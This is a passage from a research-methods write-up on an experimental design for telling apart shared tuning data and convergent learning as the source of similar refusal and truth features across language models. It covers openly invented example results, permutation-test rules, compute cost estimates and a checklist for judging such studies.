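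The experimenter should also check that the grid can detect an effect of 0.10. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a registered protocol, recommends simulating the complete design in advance instead of calculating power afterwards. Here, the experimenter would generate thousands of artificial 18-by-18 score tables with an effect of 0.10 and realistic variation between bases and seeds, then run the planned analysis on each. If fewer than 80% of the tables satisfy rule 2, the grid needs more bases, or the smallest detectable difference has to be larger.

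### Invented results, and one change that reverses the verdict

All the scores below are invented. The floor is 0.10 for both features.

| Tuning set | Bases | Pairs | Refusal | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same base, tuned twice | 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Same | Same corpus, new seed | 9 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Same | A1 with A2 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Same | A1 or A2 with B | 24 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Different | Same base | 18 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
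| Different | Same corpus, new seed | 18 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Different | A1 with A2 | 24 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Different | A1 or A2 with B | 48 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first row gives the highest similarity that two tuning runs can reach. In the second row, a new pretraining seed lowers similarity by about 0.10 for both features, so starting weights and data order matter. In the third, the models share no pretraining documents, but the scores hardly change. In the fourth, a different source lowers similarity by another 0.06 for refusal and 0.09 for truth.

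The models in the fifth row share a base but not a tuning set. Refusal is 0.24 lower than in the first row and truth is 0.01 lower, as expected if refusal comes from post-training and truth from the base. The last three rows repeat the second to fourth with different tuning sets. In each, refusal is 0.22 lower than in the matching row and truth is 0.01 lower, so E is 0.22 for refusal and 0.01 for truth, and D is 0.21.

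Suppose the real labels give the largest D of all 7,776 arrangements. Rule 2 then applies, and shared tuning data contribute to the similarity in refusal. The last row gives V = (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 50%. Suppose also that the two bases from corpus B give V values of 47% and 53%, and that the students of the two teachers score 0.56 with each other and 0.52 with the human-taught models. Rule 5 then applies as well, and the verdict is that both explanations hold in part. Sharing a tuning set accounts for 0.22 of the 0.40 drop in refusal similarity between the first and last rows, and convergent learning can explain at most the half that remains.

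If the refusal score in the last row were 0.14 instead of 0.50, V would fall to 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. If both of corpus B's bases were also below 20%, rule 4 would count the result against convergent learning. Models with different tuning sets would still score 0.56 if their corpora were halves of the same web text, but they would have almost nothing in common if one of them had learned from older books. Whatever the first pair shares must therefore come from the web text. It could be a habit of web writers, or chatbot transcripts that slipped into both halves and acted as a hidden teacher, so the next step would be to search the corpora for transcripts.

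An experimenter who looked only at the average of all 90 pairs that share neither base nor tuning set would miss this, because that average falls only from 0.53 to 0.34, still well above the floor.

### What the design costs

Minder and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in 790 GPU-hours, using Nvidia GH200 chips. Six base models of that size would take 4,740 GPU-hours. A tuning run on their 300,000 conversations has about 0.15% as many tokens, so it would take just over one GPU-hour at the same speed. Padding slows tuning, so a cautious allowance is 12 GPU-hours per run, or 288 for the 24 runs. Minder and colleagues used about 160 GPU-hours to generate tuning answers with a model of 35 billion weights, so two teachers would take about 320. The total is about 5,350 GPU-hours, nearly 90% of it for pretraining.

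Other published GPU-hour figures vary widely. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained a model of the same size on the same number of tokens with AMD chips and reports 10,752 GPU-hours. It counts each of the two processors on a chip as a GPU, but even half that figure is almost seven times what Minder and colleagues needed. *Pythia* (2023) reports 4,830 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips for one billion weights, while *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured 5,700. At the low end, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models with 259 million weights in about 28 GPU-hours each.

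| Source of the estimate | Weights | GPU-hours per base | Six bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* | 259 million | 28 | 167 |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 790 | 4,740 |
| *Pythia* | 1 billion | 4,830 | 28,980 |
| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 6,300 | 37,800 |
| *Register Always Matters* | 1.7 billion | 10,752 | 64,512 |

The rows use different chips and training lengths, so they give only a range. Runs also fail, and the Pythia researchers had to train their whole family of models a second time. Doubling the budget to about 10,700 GPU-hours would cover a full retraining here. Willison (2026) gives a cost of about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the design costs about $16,000, or $32,000 with the doubled budget, plus pay for the people who write a tuning set.

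The quoted run reproduced the capability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and six base models of that quality would cost about $440. Models that weak may not learn to tell different kinds of refusal apart, so they are better suited to testing the pipeline than to answering the question.

On a small budget, the study would compare models that share only a tuning set with models that share neither a tuning set nor a base, for refusal and truth. It would use OLMo 2, TinyLlama and a Pythia model, three released bases with separate starting weights. Tuning each base on the three sets gives nine models and 36 pairs, of which nine share only a tuning set and 18 share neither. The labels have 36 distinct arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.028. With only two bases, it would be 0.17. The tuning takes about 110 GPU-hours by the allowance above, and less with smaller sets. The three bases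 probably learned from some of the same web pages, so this comparison can show whether shared tuning data matter, but it can't rule out shared documents as the source of any remaining similarity.

### Checklist for judging a study

1. List the channels that the comparison cuts and those it leaves open. If no pair of models lacks all of them at once, the study cannot show how much similarity convergence could explain.
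2. Count the independent training runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats one run from one seed as the unit of replication and the checkpoints of that run as repeated measurements. A study with hundreds of pairs may have only two or three bases.
3. Work out the smallest p-value the shuffling allows, and check that it moved whole models within the right groups. A p-value of exactly zero is an error. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found that many programs return one because they leave out the real arrangement. The formula that Zhu and colleagues used in their weight tests avoids this by adding 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles, and *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that it is exact when no two arrangements are equivalent.
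4. Look for a ceiling from repeated runs and a floor from untrained models, both computed with the same measure, layers and inputs as the main result.
5. Check that the study measured a pretraining feature in the same models as a control.
6. Ask whether the students show the trait equally strongly, and what happened to those that did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) picked the checkpoint at which each student showed its planted quirk about as often as its teacher did, to within one standard error. It reported 87 students and explained why it had excluded nine others.
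7. Look for contamination checks on the corpora and on any tuning data that people supposedly wrote.
8. Compare the number of teachers with the conclusion. A claim about "distillation" from one or two teachers is a claim about those teachers.
9. Find the result that the researchers said in advance would count against their preferred explanation. If there is none, ask whether any outcome would have changed their conclusion.
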